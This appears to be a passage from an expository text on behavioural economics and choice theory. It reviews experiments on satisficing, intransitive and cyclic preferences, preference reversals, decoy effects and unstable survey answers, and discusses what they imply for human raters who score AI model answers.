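| Menu size | Simple sums, provisional choices recorded | Complex sums, provisional choices recorded | Simple sums, standard task | Complex sums, standard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 6.36 | 10.05 | 8.41 |
| 20 | 11.18 | 9.95 | 11.73 | 8.39 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 10.84 | 16.38 | 10.39 |

In Caplin and colleagues' estimates, thresholds fall with complexity at every menu size. They describe this fall in their results section, but write in their introduction that thresholds rise with complexity. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), reproduce the first two columns and also describe a fall. The theory of optimal search predicts a fall, because harder sums take more effort to read.

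The same theory does not predict that thresholds rise with menu size, because the best threshold does not depend on how many sums remain. If the students' thresholds in the standard task had been optimal, working out one more simple sum would have been as bad as losing 32 cents in a menu of 10, but only 6 cents in a menu of 40. The sums were equally hard in both menus, so the thresholds were probably not optimal.

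Caplin and colleagues suggest that in everyday life people search more in large menus to learn what is available, and that the students brought this habit into the laboratory. The students may also have aimed for a prize close to the best they could expect, which with this distribution of prizes is about $12 in a menu of 10 and $17 in a menu of 40.

Whatever the cause, a threshold that rises with menu size violates beta, so no single utility function represents what a student would accept from every menu. For example, with the second task's thresholds for simple sums, she would accept either $11 or $16 from a menu of 10 sums, but only the $16 if the experimenter added 30 more. If the experimenter then rewrote the 40 sums with seven operations each, her threshold would fall to $10.84 and she would accept the $11 again, so what she accepts also depends on how the options are written.

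These thresholds are averages over many students, so some students' thresholds may not have moved. The smallest menu had 10 options, whereas raters of AI answers usually see two. If thresholds kept falling as menus shrank, comparisons of two answers would reveal the least about differences between good answers.

People can also change their threshold during a single search, though they don't always do so when they should. In Brown, Flinn and Schotter's (2011) *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, a constant threshold paid best, but participants' thresholds fell sharply over time. In Caplin's second task, a falling threshold would have been best because later selections were less likely to count, but there was little evidence that the students lowered theirs. Caplin and colleagues think the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings,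 as Simon originally proposed.

*When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) observed thresholds directly by having people state them. Each of 48 participants faced 100 problems, each with a hidden set of payoffs between 1 and 100. A participant could take the lowest payoff for free or pay a fee for the highest. As often as she liked, she could also pay a different fee to name a threshold and learn whether any payoff reached it. When she stopped, she received the lowest payoff that reached the highest threshold she knew to be attainable, minus her fees.

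In one of their examples, the payoffs are 9, 18, 19, 55 and 75. Testing a threshold costs 1, and buying the highest payoff costs 10. Taking the lowest payoff earns 9, and buying the highest earns 75 − 10 = 65. Someone who tests thresholds of 40 and then 70, and succeeds both times, earns 75 − 2 = 73.

Hey and colleagues tested Charles Manski's theory about people who do not know the probabilities of the payoffs. In this theory, a person minimises the largest amount by which she could fall short of the best possible result. If she tests thresholds, she should always name the midpoint of the remaining range, so she starts at about 50 and then tries about 75 or 25, depending on the answer. The participants came fairly close, naming thresholds about 7 points above the midpoint on average.

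Participants were worse at deciding when to search. Only 56% of their choices between the three strategies matched the theory, and they took the lowest payoff without searching in half the problems, although the theory recommended this in only 17.5%. But they earned more on average than the theory's strategy would have, 31.8 points against 24.3, so they may have been pursuing a different goal, such as the highest average income.

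The thresholds in this experiment were guesses about what was available. A participant who succeeded at 50 and then tried 75 might still settle for 60 if the second test failed, so treating her thresholds as fixed standards of quality would misrepresent her preferences.

### Wine in an online survey

In *A simple satisficing model*, Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) went outside the laboratory and asked people in the UK which wines they would buy. Some respondents saw three, six or nine wines at once, and an option to buy none. Another 424 respondents started with only the option to buy none and could click to reveal up to nine wines, one at a time, so the researchers knew the order in which each person saw the wines.

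When nine wines appeared together, respondents chose the first 12% of the time and the last 5%. A satisficing model can explain this if people read from left to right, but so can a utility model that gives each position its own bonus. Once Sandorf and colleagues included those bonuses, adding a threshold improved the log-likelihood by less than 1.5 units in each of the three groups that saw every wine at once, and by 27 units in the group that revealed wines one at a time. The 27-unit improvement is strong statistical support for one extra parameter, but the researchers note that allowing for differences in people's tastes could improve the fit more.

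In almost 60% of the one-at-a-time choices, respondents took the latest option they had revealed and left others hidden, as satisficers would. But in just over half of those cases, they revealed no wines and bought none. They may have been content with no wine, or may just have wanted to finish the survey.

Allowing for a threshold barely changed the estimated utilities of the wines' features. In the one-at-a-time group, for example, the price coefficient went from −0.106 to −0.110. An analyst who ignored satisficing but allowed for position would therefore have reached much the same view of what these respondents liked.

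### Options without a known value

Using money let Caplin and colleagues identify mistakes, but it also meant that their experiment could not test whether the students had a utility function. A student who works out an arithmetic sum has nothing more to learn about its value, whereas a rater who finishes reading an essay may still not know how good it is. If she switches from one essay to another, an experimenter cannot tell whether she has corrected a mistake, made one, or changed her mind about what matters. Reutskaja and colleagues measured value by each student's earlier ratings, but those ratings are also quick judgements that might change on another day.

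Caplin and Dean's theory offers a test that does not require known values. If raters had to keep their current favourite selected while they read, some utility function would explain all of a rater's switches exactly when those switches contained no cycle. A fixed threshold adds further restrictions, because a rater who keeps reading has shown that her current favourite is not good enough. Suppose a rater makes these choices from three pairs of essays:

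- From A and B, she selects A and then switches to B.
- From A and C, she selects A and keeps it.
- From B and C, she selects C and keeps it.

The first pair shows that she prefers B to A and that A falls below her threshold. She must therefore have read C before settling for A in the second pair, so C is worse than A and falls below the threshold too. In the third pair she should have kept reading after C, found B and switched to it. No fixed threshold explains her choices, but an incomplete search without a threshold could, because she may never have read B in the third pair.

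A rater who judged essays only by their length could still pass this test.

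## Laboratory experiments on whether choices are consistent

Laboratory tests of utility usually look for cycles, because a cycle of strict preferences rules out every utility function at once. The most influential of them comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who tried to produce cycles on purpose. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize:

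| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as a black sector of a disc, which made the chances harder to compare. Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference of 1/24 between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. Between a and e, they would notice the difference of 4/24 and take the better chance. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. The coffee drinker who could not taste one lump of sugar had the same kind of cycle. Ignoring small differences can seem sensible when a measurement is unreliable. For example, an employer might treat two applicants as equally bright if their IQ scores differ by less than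 three points, and then hire the more experienced one.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices tended towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had cycles, five of which were statistically significant in his test. The first student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly when interviewed afterwards. Asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

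Because Tversky screened the participants, his experiment does not show how common cycles are, and he did not claim that it did. He gave some indication by testing 36 other students in a single session. Thirteen met his screening criterion with these gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, and eight did when he made the steps between the prizes smaller.

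In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen of 36 students passed the screening, and for each of them he designed new applicants based on the difference in ability that the student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples of applicants produced cycles. Transitive preferences with noise would have produced about 20%, and his rule about 30%.

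### Comparing one attribute at a time

Preferences can form cycles even when people ignore no information. Tversky also considered people who compare two options on each attribute, decide how much each difference counts, and add up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose a rater scores three answers for accuracy, clarity and completeness, and gives larger differences disproportionate weight, so that a difference of 2 counts four times as much as a difference of 1.

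| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 1 point lower than B on accuracy and on clarity but 2 points higher on completeness. The 2-point difference counts as 4, so A comes out ahead by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A. If the rater had added up each answer's scores first, all three totals would have been 3. Tversky thought people were more likely to add up totals when they see the options one after another, and more likely to compare attribute by attribute when the attributes are displayed side by side. A rater with two answers on her screen is closer to the side-by-side case, at least if she can pick out the attributes in running text.

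### Cycles without cyclic preferences

Tversky inferred preferences from majority choices, and majority choices can form a cycle even if every single choice follows a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her two of three meeting places each time. She picks the alumni center over the library in two thirds of cases, the library over the coffee shop in two thirds, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in two thirds. He starts to doubt her rationality. But she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Her rankings are:

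- Monday: alumni center, library, coffee shop.
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni center.
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni center, library.

Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore test for something else, which is whether a person's choice rates could come from a mixture of rankings. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaged over any mixture of rankings, the rates of these three choices must add up to between 1 and 2. Since the rate of C over A is 1 minus the rate of A over C, this is the same as

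0 ≤ p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle condition. With up to five options, rates that meet it for every triple fit some mixture of rankings. The adviser's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Another adviser in the example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices contain no cycle, but his rates give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them.

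Tversky's first student chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, so the first two rates minus the third equal 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, each rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of this student's rates together, they found that chance would produce a departure this large about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight students broke the condition, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had reanalysed the data using Tversky's majority standard but correcting his statistics, and they also found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over the previous 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the 1985 reanalysis.

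They then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening. The students chose among Tversky's gambles with the prizes adjusted for inflation, among five gambles with equal average winnings, and among five gambles for prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student compared every pair in each set 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier choices harder to remember. This gave 54 sets of choice rates, three for each student. In the results listed for each student, 36 of these sets met the triangle condition exactly, although the article's discussion gives the number as 23. Only two sets broke it significantly, and both came from the same student, so the other 17 students met the condition in all three sets, allowing for chance.

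A test that few participants fail might be too weak to detect violations. To check this, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that violated the condition and simulated 20 choices per pair from each. Their test detected the violation in 77% of cases. This is an average over violations of all sizes, and the test would detect small ones less often.

### What the triangle condition can miss

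Some cyclic preferences satisfy the triangle condition. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the reverse cycle on the other half. She chooses each option half the time in every pair, so her rates give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which satisfies the condition even though her preferences are never transitive. The cycles cannot be detected from her overall rates, but the combination of choices she makes on any one day would reveal them.

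In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objected to the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for each choice. He proposed instead that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of choices but sometimes makes errors. An analyst can estimate the error rates by repeating pairs within a block, and then look at which choices occur together.

Errors can also make a person with a fixed ranking fail the condition. Suppose someone always prefers A to B and B to C, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time on those pairs and 25% of the time on A and C. Her choice rates give 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. A 25% error rate would be odd if A is much better than C, but less odd if A and C have less in common and so are harder to compare.

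The two sides agreed more about the data than about the method. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists three attempts to repeat Tversky's study, one by Regenwetter and colleagues and two involving Birnbaum. None of them reproduced the pattern of cycles Tversky had reported.

### Cycles that noise cannot explain

Response times provide a stronger test. *Time Will Tell* proves that if people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger, an option chosen more often than the other within every time limit has the higher average utility. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) extends the method to people who may not have a utility function. It applies the test to each pair of options separately and looks for cycles in the results.

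If a person has some utility function on every occasion, her utility differences cancel around any cycle:

(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0.

On any one occasion, the differences in a person's utility between A and B, B and C, and C and A add up to zero. Their averages must therefore add up to zero too, even if her utilities change from one occasion to the next. So if a test shows that the average difference favours A over B, B over C and C over A, no transitive preferences can explain her choices, even if they vary. This holds for noise of any shape, as long as it averages zero.

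The adviser who walks to the nearest building would not cause a false alarm. On Mondays and Fridays she picks the alumni center over the library, when it is one place higher in her ranking. On Wednesdays she picks the library, which is then two places higher. If she answers faster when the difference is larger, she picks the library faster but the alumni center more often, so the test does not show which she prefers.

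Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. They first checked how quickly people made the choices that formed cycles. Noise should mostly affect close decisions, which are slow, so it should rarely produce a cycle made up only of quick choices. In the first experiment, majority choices formed cycles in 21% of the places where they could have, and in 54% of those cycles the person made every choice faster than their own median response time. In the second experiment, the figures were 15% and 90%.

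The full test is stricter, and it often gives no answer. It settled every comparison in about a fifth of the possible cycles in the first experiment and about half in the second. Of those, the share that turned out to be real violations of transitivity was 20% for the median participant in the first experiment and 9% in the second. One participant in the second experiment made these choices:

- $400 with a 41% chance over $425 with a 38% chance, in 65% of trials.
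- $425 with a 38% chance over $450 with a 35% chance, in 90% of trials.
- $450 with a 35% chance over $400 with a 41% chance, in 60% of trials.

The participant's response times confirmed all three preferences. The most common violations in the two experiments were chains of small trade-offs that people accepted one at a time but would not accept in a single large step, which is close to what Tversky had in mind. Both experiments used gambles that researchers had chosen to provoke cycles, so the violation rates are probably higher than for ordinary choices.

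A mixture of rankings describes most people in these experiments well, but not perfectly. Even when it fits, it is a weaker result than a single utility function. The adviser has a utility function on each day, but no single function reproduces her choices for the week, and a score fitted to all of them would rate the three meeting places as equal. An analyst who knew where she was teaching could predict her choices much better.

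### Choosing a gamble and putting a price on it

A utility function can also fail without cycles, because the same person may rank two options differently when a researcher asks about them in a different way. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment on pairs of gambles with similar average winnings. One gamble in each pair offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a lower chance of a large prize. The 173 participants chose between the gambles in each pair, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier gamble but putting a higher price on the safer one, was rare.

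The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out, as they put it, to discredit this result because it threatened the economic theory of preference. They listed possible explanations that would leave the theory intact, including weak incentives, confusion, and the suspicions of participants who knew that the experimenters were psychologists. In experiments published in 1979, they tried to rule out these explanations. In one of their pairs of gambles, the safer gamble paid $4 with a chance of 35/36 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier one paid $16 with a chance of 11/36 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average.

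Forty-four students made hypothetical choices, and 46 others played for real money under a payment rule that made it best to state their true prices. When students in the hypothetical group chose the safer gamble, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time. With real money, the figure was 70%. When students chose the riskier gamble, they put a higher price on the safer one only about 10% to 13% of the time. Random error would produce this difference only if errors were much more likely in one direction.

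If a stated price is the amount of money a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, a reversal implies a cycle in their preferences. Suppose someone chooses the safer gamble but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. She then prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, finds the riskier one as good as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the safer gamble.

But the price may not measure her preference. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each gamble and a sum of money between the two prices, such as $5. If her preferences are cyclic, she will take the riskier gamble over $5, and $5 over the safer gamble. If she has overpriced the riskier gamble, she will take $5 over it, although she had said it was worth $6. They found that only about a tenth of reversals reflected cycles, and about two thirds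 came from overpricing the riskier gamble alone. They attributed the overpricing to people giving more weight to a gamble's dollar payoffs when they have to answer in dollars.

So one utility function may fit a person's choices and another her prices, with no cycle in either. More data on her choices or prices would not make the two agree. The choices between gambles and money are a reason to distrust the prices as a guide to what she prefers in this case, but they do not show that choices are right in general.

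### Judging options singly and side by side

Developers can ask raters either to score answers one at a time or to compare two. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that these two methods can rank the same options in opposite orders. In one of his studies, students imagined that they were looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. Some students saw both, and others saw only one of them. On average they were willing to pay:

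| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation was that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 20,000 means little by itself, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries lets people compare the number of entries, which most think matters more than the cover.

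Some students saw one dictionary and others saw both, so no individual student contradicted herself. But the groups were similar, and a single utility function for the average student cannot produce both rows of the table.

The same thing could happen with tax advice. A rater who scores one answer may notice its typing errors but not that it leaves out half of the available reliefs. She would see the gap if a fuller answer were next to it. If so, raters would give a polished answer the higher score but prefer a more complete one when comparing the two. A company could not remove the disagreement by rescaling the scores, because the two methods rank the answers differently.

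Comparisons would be the better method in that example because they reveal something the rater cares about, but they can also make her care about a difference that would never matter in use. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will affect them later, when they have only one. Someone choosing between two televisions in a shop may pay a lot for a slightly sharper picture that she would not have missed at home. The user of an AI system usually reads one answer, so a small difference in style that decides a rater's comparison may not matter to the user.

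### Adding a decoy

Marketing researchers have found a simple way to get people to violate alpha, Sen's condition on how choices change when a menu shrinks. Suppose restaurant A has better food than restaurant B, but B is closer. A third restaurant, C, is further away than A, and its food is worse than A's but better than B's. There is no reason to choose C over A, but adding C can lead people to switch from B to A, perhaps because it gives them an easy argument for A.

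Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this decoy effect in 1982. They had 153 students choose among hypothetical options in six categories, including cars, restaurants and beers, with and without a decoy. Adding the decoy usually increased the share of the option that dominated it. Neither a fixed ranking nor random utility allows a new option to increase an existing option's share, so the result is a problem for both. The trips to London with and without coffee showed the same effect, which De Peuter and colleagues explain by cognitive limits.

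Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. In a series of studies published in 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when numbers described every attribute, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. It typically vanished when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce the effect gave reliable results. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of these studies did not meet the conditions the effect requires. For example, people must notice that one option dominates the decoy, and must not already strongly prefer one of the other two options.

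These limits make decoys less of a concern when people rate AI answers, because raters read text rather than rows of numbers and usually see only two answers at a time. A company that asks raters to rank four or more answers has more reason to be careful, especially if one answer is an obviously worse version of another.

### How close people come to a utility function

A person with one small cycle may still be close to having a utility function, but counting cycles is a poor way to measure how close. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, and two people who always prefer the higher number, with one exception each. The first person prefers 0 to 2, which creates one cycle of three options. The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100 such cycles, because this person also prefers 101 to every number in between and each of those numbers to 0. In both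 cases, changing one judgement would remove every cycle.

Economists often use purchases instead, where they can measure the size of a violation in money. The shopper who contradicted herself over apples and oranges paid $4 each time, when the other basket would have cost $2. Afriat proposed an index, now called the critical cost efficiency index, which is the share of the budget left after cutting it just enough to remove the contradiction. The shopper's index is 0.5, because her contradiction disappears only if we treat her as having had $2 to spend instead of $4. If the other basket had cost $3.80 on one of the two occasions, a 5% cut would have been enough, and her index would be 0.95. Someone whose purchases fit a utility function perfectly has an index of 1.

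*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) cites a result that connects this index to just noticeable differences, so a person who scores slightly below 1 may be unable to tell similar baskets apart.

In a study published in 2014, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman applied the index to the choices of 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch population. Each participant made 25 decisions on a computer, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. Participants knew that the computer would pay out only one account, with an even chance of either. The price of putting money into each account changed between decisions, so the budgets overlapped in ways that gave people many opportunities to contradict themselves.

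The average index was 0.88, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average before some utility function fitted all of a participant's choices. Simulated participants who chose at random scored much lower. Men and younger, better educated and richer people were more consistent. A difference of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics. They suggested that consistency in the experiment measures something about the quality of people's decisions outside it, though the correlation cannot rule out other explanations.

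An index of 1 shows only that some utility function fits the participant's choices. A participant who always put everything into the first account would score 1, because a utility function that puts almost all the weight on that account reproduces her choices. But whenever the first account cost twice as much as the second, she could have had the same chance of winning twice the money by putting everything into the second account instead.

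Echenique and colleagues therefore measured how close people come to maximising expected utility, which requires weighing the two accounts by their probabilities. Their measure is the smallest change to a person's beliefs, utilities or prices that would make the person's choices fit expected utility. They applied it to the Dutch data and two similar experiments, each with more than 1,000 participants. Many people with an index near 1 were far from maximising expected utility. Some of them chose worse prizes at the same odds, as in the example of the first account.

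Participants in these budget experiments answer each question once, so the results do not show whether they would choose the same way again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this with 308 people in the UK and Germany. They showed 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries five times each, without telling participants how they had done. Participants could also put off a choice at a small expected cost, so nobody had to pick a lottery without having a preference.

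In the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that fitted a utility function with no ties, nearly twice as many as in the first. Only about a quarter made choices that fitted a single utility function across all 75 decisions, even allowing for ties. About half of this group had at least one tie. A tie is a reasonable explanation when someone switches between two lotteries but is otherwise consistent. But Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that an analyst who treats every inconsistency as a tie would find indifference almost everywhere.

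People also decided faster in later rounds. They may have worked out what they wanted, or they may have settled on a simple rule, such as taking the lottery with the highest chance of a good prize. Either would make them quicker and more consistent. As the rounds went on, fewer people chose lotteries that were worse in every respect, which suggests that at least some of the learning improved their choices. Participants who became consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent.

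### Letting people correct their choices

When Tversky showed one of his students that the student's choices between college applicants formed a cycle, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule of ignoring small differences, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". He wanted his choices to be transitive but also accepted a rule that makes them intransitive.

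Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck studied this kind of conflict in the laboratory in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first read rules that correspond to axioms of choice theory, such as transitivity and independence, and said which ones they wanted their decisions to follow. They had a financial reason to answer honestly, because the experimenters might use a rule they had selected to make a choice for them. Participants then chose between lotteries. If a participant's choices broke a rule she had selected, the experimenters showed her the conflict, and she could change her choices, give up the rule, or leave both as they were.

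Most participants selected the standard axioms. Many whose choices broke an axiom changed those choices to fit it, and they were more likely to do this than to give up the axiom. For these people, at least some violations were mistakes by their own standards, and a utility function fitted to their revised choices would be closer to what they endorse than one fitted to their original choices.

People don't always side with the axioms. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against Savage's version of independence, and most of those who had violated it kept their original choices. An important difference is that Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the rules before they had made any choices to defend. People who have just endorsed a rule may also change their choices to avoid looking inconsistent to the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants leave conflicts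 between their rules and choices in place, which should have reduced this pressure but may not have removed it.

Even a sincere revision may not uncover a utility function that was there all along. Suppose a rater has marked A over B, B over C and C over A, and wants her preferences to be transitive. She can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three marks:

- Reversing C over A gives the ranking A, B, C.
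- Reversing A over B gives the ranking B, C, A.
- Reversing B over C gives the ranking C, A, B.

Each answer comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. She has to change at least one mark to make her choices transitive, but transitivity doesn't determine which one. Reversing the mark she made most carelessly probably gives a ranking that is a better guide to what she thinks. But if she reverses whichever mark the experimenter shows her last, the ranking depends on the order in which the experimenter shows them.

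An experiment could tell these cases apart by asking people to repair the same cycle on two occasions, with the three choices in a different order each time. Arriving at the same ranking both times would be evidence of a preference behind their inconsistent choices. If the ranking changed with the order, each revision would have created the utility function that fits the revised choices.

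## Survey respondents and AI raters asked the same question twice

Survey researchers test for a lasting preference by asking a person the same question twice, months or years apart. This is simpler than asking people to repair the same cycle twice.

The best-known results come from interviews with American voters between 1956 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical policy question in two successive interviews, usually about two years apart. If everyone had tossed a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Nobody had interviewed members of Congress repeatedly, so Converse used their votes to estimate that 18 in 20 would have kept to their side.

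People's loyalty to a party changed far less than their views on any policy. Among policies, views on school desegregation were the most stable, and views on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and utilities were the least. Converse suspected that the typical respondent had never considered this last question before and would never think about it again "except when being interviewed". When people give an answer without having an opinion, political scientists call it a non-attitude.

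A rater with a non-attitude has no preference that a utility function could represent, but researchers can detect this from her ratings only if she judges the same answers more than once.

### Missing opinions or vague questions

Repetition does not show why an answer changed. Suppose a question has two sides with equal support, and 65% of people give the same answer twice, as in Converse's interviews. Two very different explanations fit:

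- 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% toss a coin. Half of the coin tossers repeat their answer by luck, so 30% + 35% = 65% agree with themselves.
- Everyone has a fixed opinion, but each answer has a 23% chance of landing on the wrong side. Both answers are right 60% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, which also gives 65%.

A third interview would not distinguish the two explanations. Any three answers to a two-sided question contain either three matching pairs or one, so the rate at which pairs match determines how often all three answers match. Both explanations therefore predict that 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. The predictions differ clearly only with many more interviews. Over ten, 30% of people would always take the same side under the first explanation, but only 8% under the second.

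The third interview does help detect gradual changes of mind, which would make the first and third answers agree less often than the first and second. On the housing question, Converse found hardly any such decline. He concluded that a small group had firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. In 1975 another political scientist, Christopher Achen, pointed out that fixed opinions and a poor measuring instrument would produce the same pattern. He estimated that people's underlying opinions were quite stable. Well-informed respondents had nearly as much trouble with the questions as everyone else, so he blamed the vagueness of the questions.

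Later research on questionnaires gives Achen some support. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviews evidence that ratings become more reliable when every point on the scale has a label in words. People can also answer differently on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one from −5 to 5. Answers became more accurate when interviewers could explain what a question meant, instead of telling a puzzled respondent that "it means whatever it means to you". Better labels would do little for someone answering at random, so at least some unstable answers must come from people with something to report.

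In 1992 John Zaller proposed a third explanation, that people hold many conflicting considerations about a political issue and answer from whichever come to mind. This resembles a random utility model. Someone who would favour one side on 75% of occasions gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which is close to the rate Converse found. She has a weak preference, which an analyst could estimate by asking her often enough.

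### How survey respondents satisfice

The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea of satisficing to surveys in 1991. To answer a question carefully, a respondent has to interpret it, search her memory, combine what she finds into a judgement and match that judgement to one of the options. If this takes too much effort, she may search her memory and form a judgement carelessly, or skip those two steps. Krosnick expected this to happen more when the question is difficult and when the respondent is less able to think it through or less motivated to answer well.

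Respondents who satisfice can use several shortcuts, and repeating a question exposes only some of them:

| Shortcut | Answer when the same question comes again | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first acceptable option | Usually the same | Reverse the order of the options |
| Agree with whatever the statement claims | The same | Ask about the opposite statement |
| Give every item the same score | The same | Include items that clearly differ |
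| Pick at random | Often different | Repeat the question |

A rater who scores every answer 70 would agree with herself perfectly. A utility function would fit her scores, but it would give every answer the same value.

Offering a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers. It lets people without an opinion avoid inventing one, but it also gives people with an opinion an easy way to avoid working it out. In 2002, Krosnick and several colleagues reported nine experiments on this trade-off. People chose "no opinion" more often late in the survey and when they had put little effort into their answers. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was left out, although they should have been if the option mainly screened out people without opinions.

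A "cannot judge" button in rating software would therefore not cleanly separate raters who have a preference from those who don't. A company could still learn from tracking when raters press it. Raters who press it mostly at the end of a shift are probably tired, but if they press it on the same few pairs at any time of day, those pairs are probably hard to judge.

### Conflicting scores for AI answers

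In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences before working out how to combine those preferences. They looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2024), people talked with AI models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms (2026), 100 people scored how harmful they thought requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

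Ghafouri and colleagues searched each dataset for pairs of similar prompts (the texts users send to the model) that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model returned the greeting and offered to help. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. No utility function can reproduce such scores if the repeated response counts as the same option each time.

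The totals are harder to interpret because similar prompts do not always get similar answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71 pairs, the rater read two different answers and may just have liked one more than the other.

The same problem could explain why the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs when only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. The median probably comes from a larger pool of pairs. In a check on their method, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 similar PRISM pairs at the same similarity cut-off, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM usually shows a rater two to four answers to her prompt at once and asks her to score each of them. If the larger pool includes answers from the same screen, many of its "inconsistencies" are just raters saying which answer they preferred. The two figures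 could also both be right for the same pool if a few people rated very many pairs and were unusually consistent.

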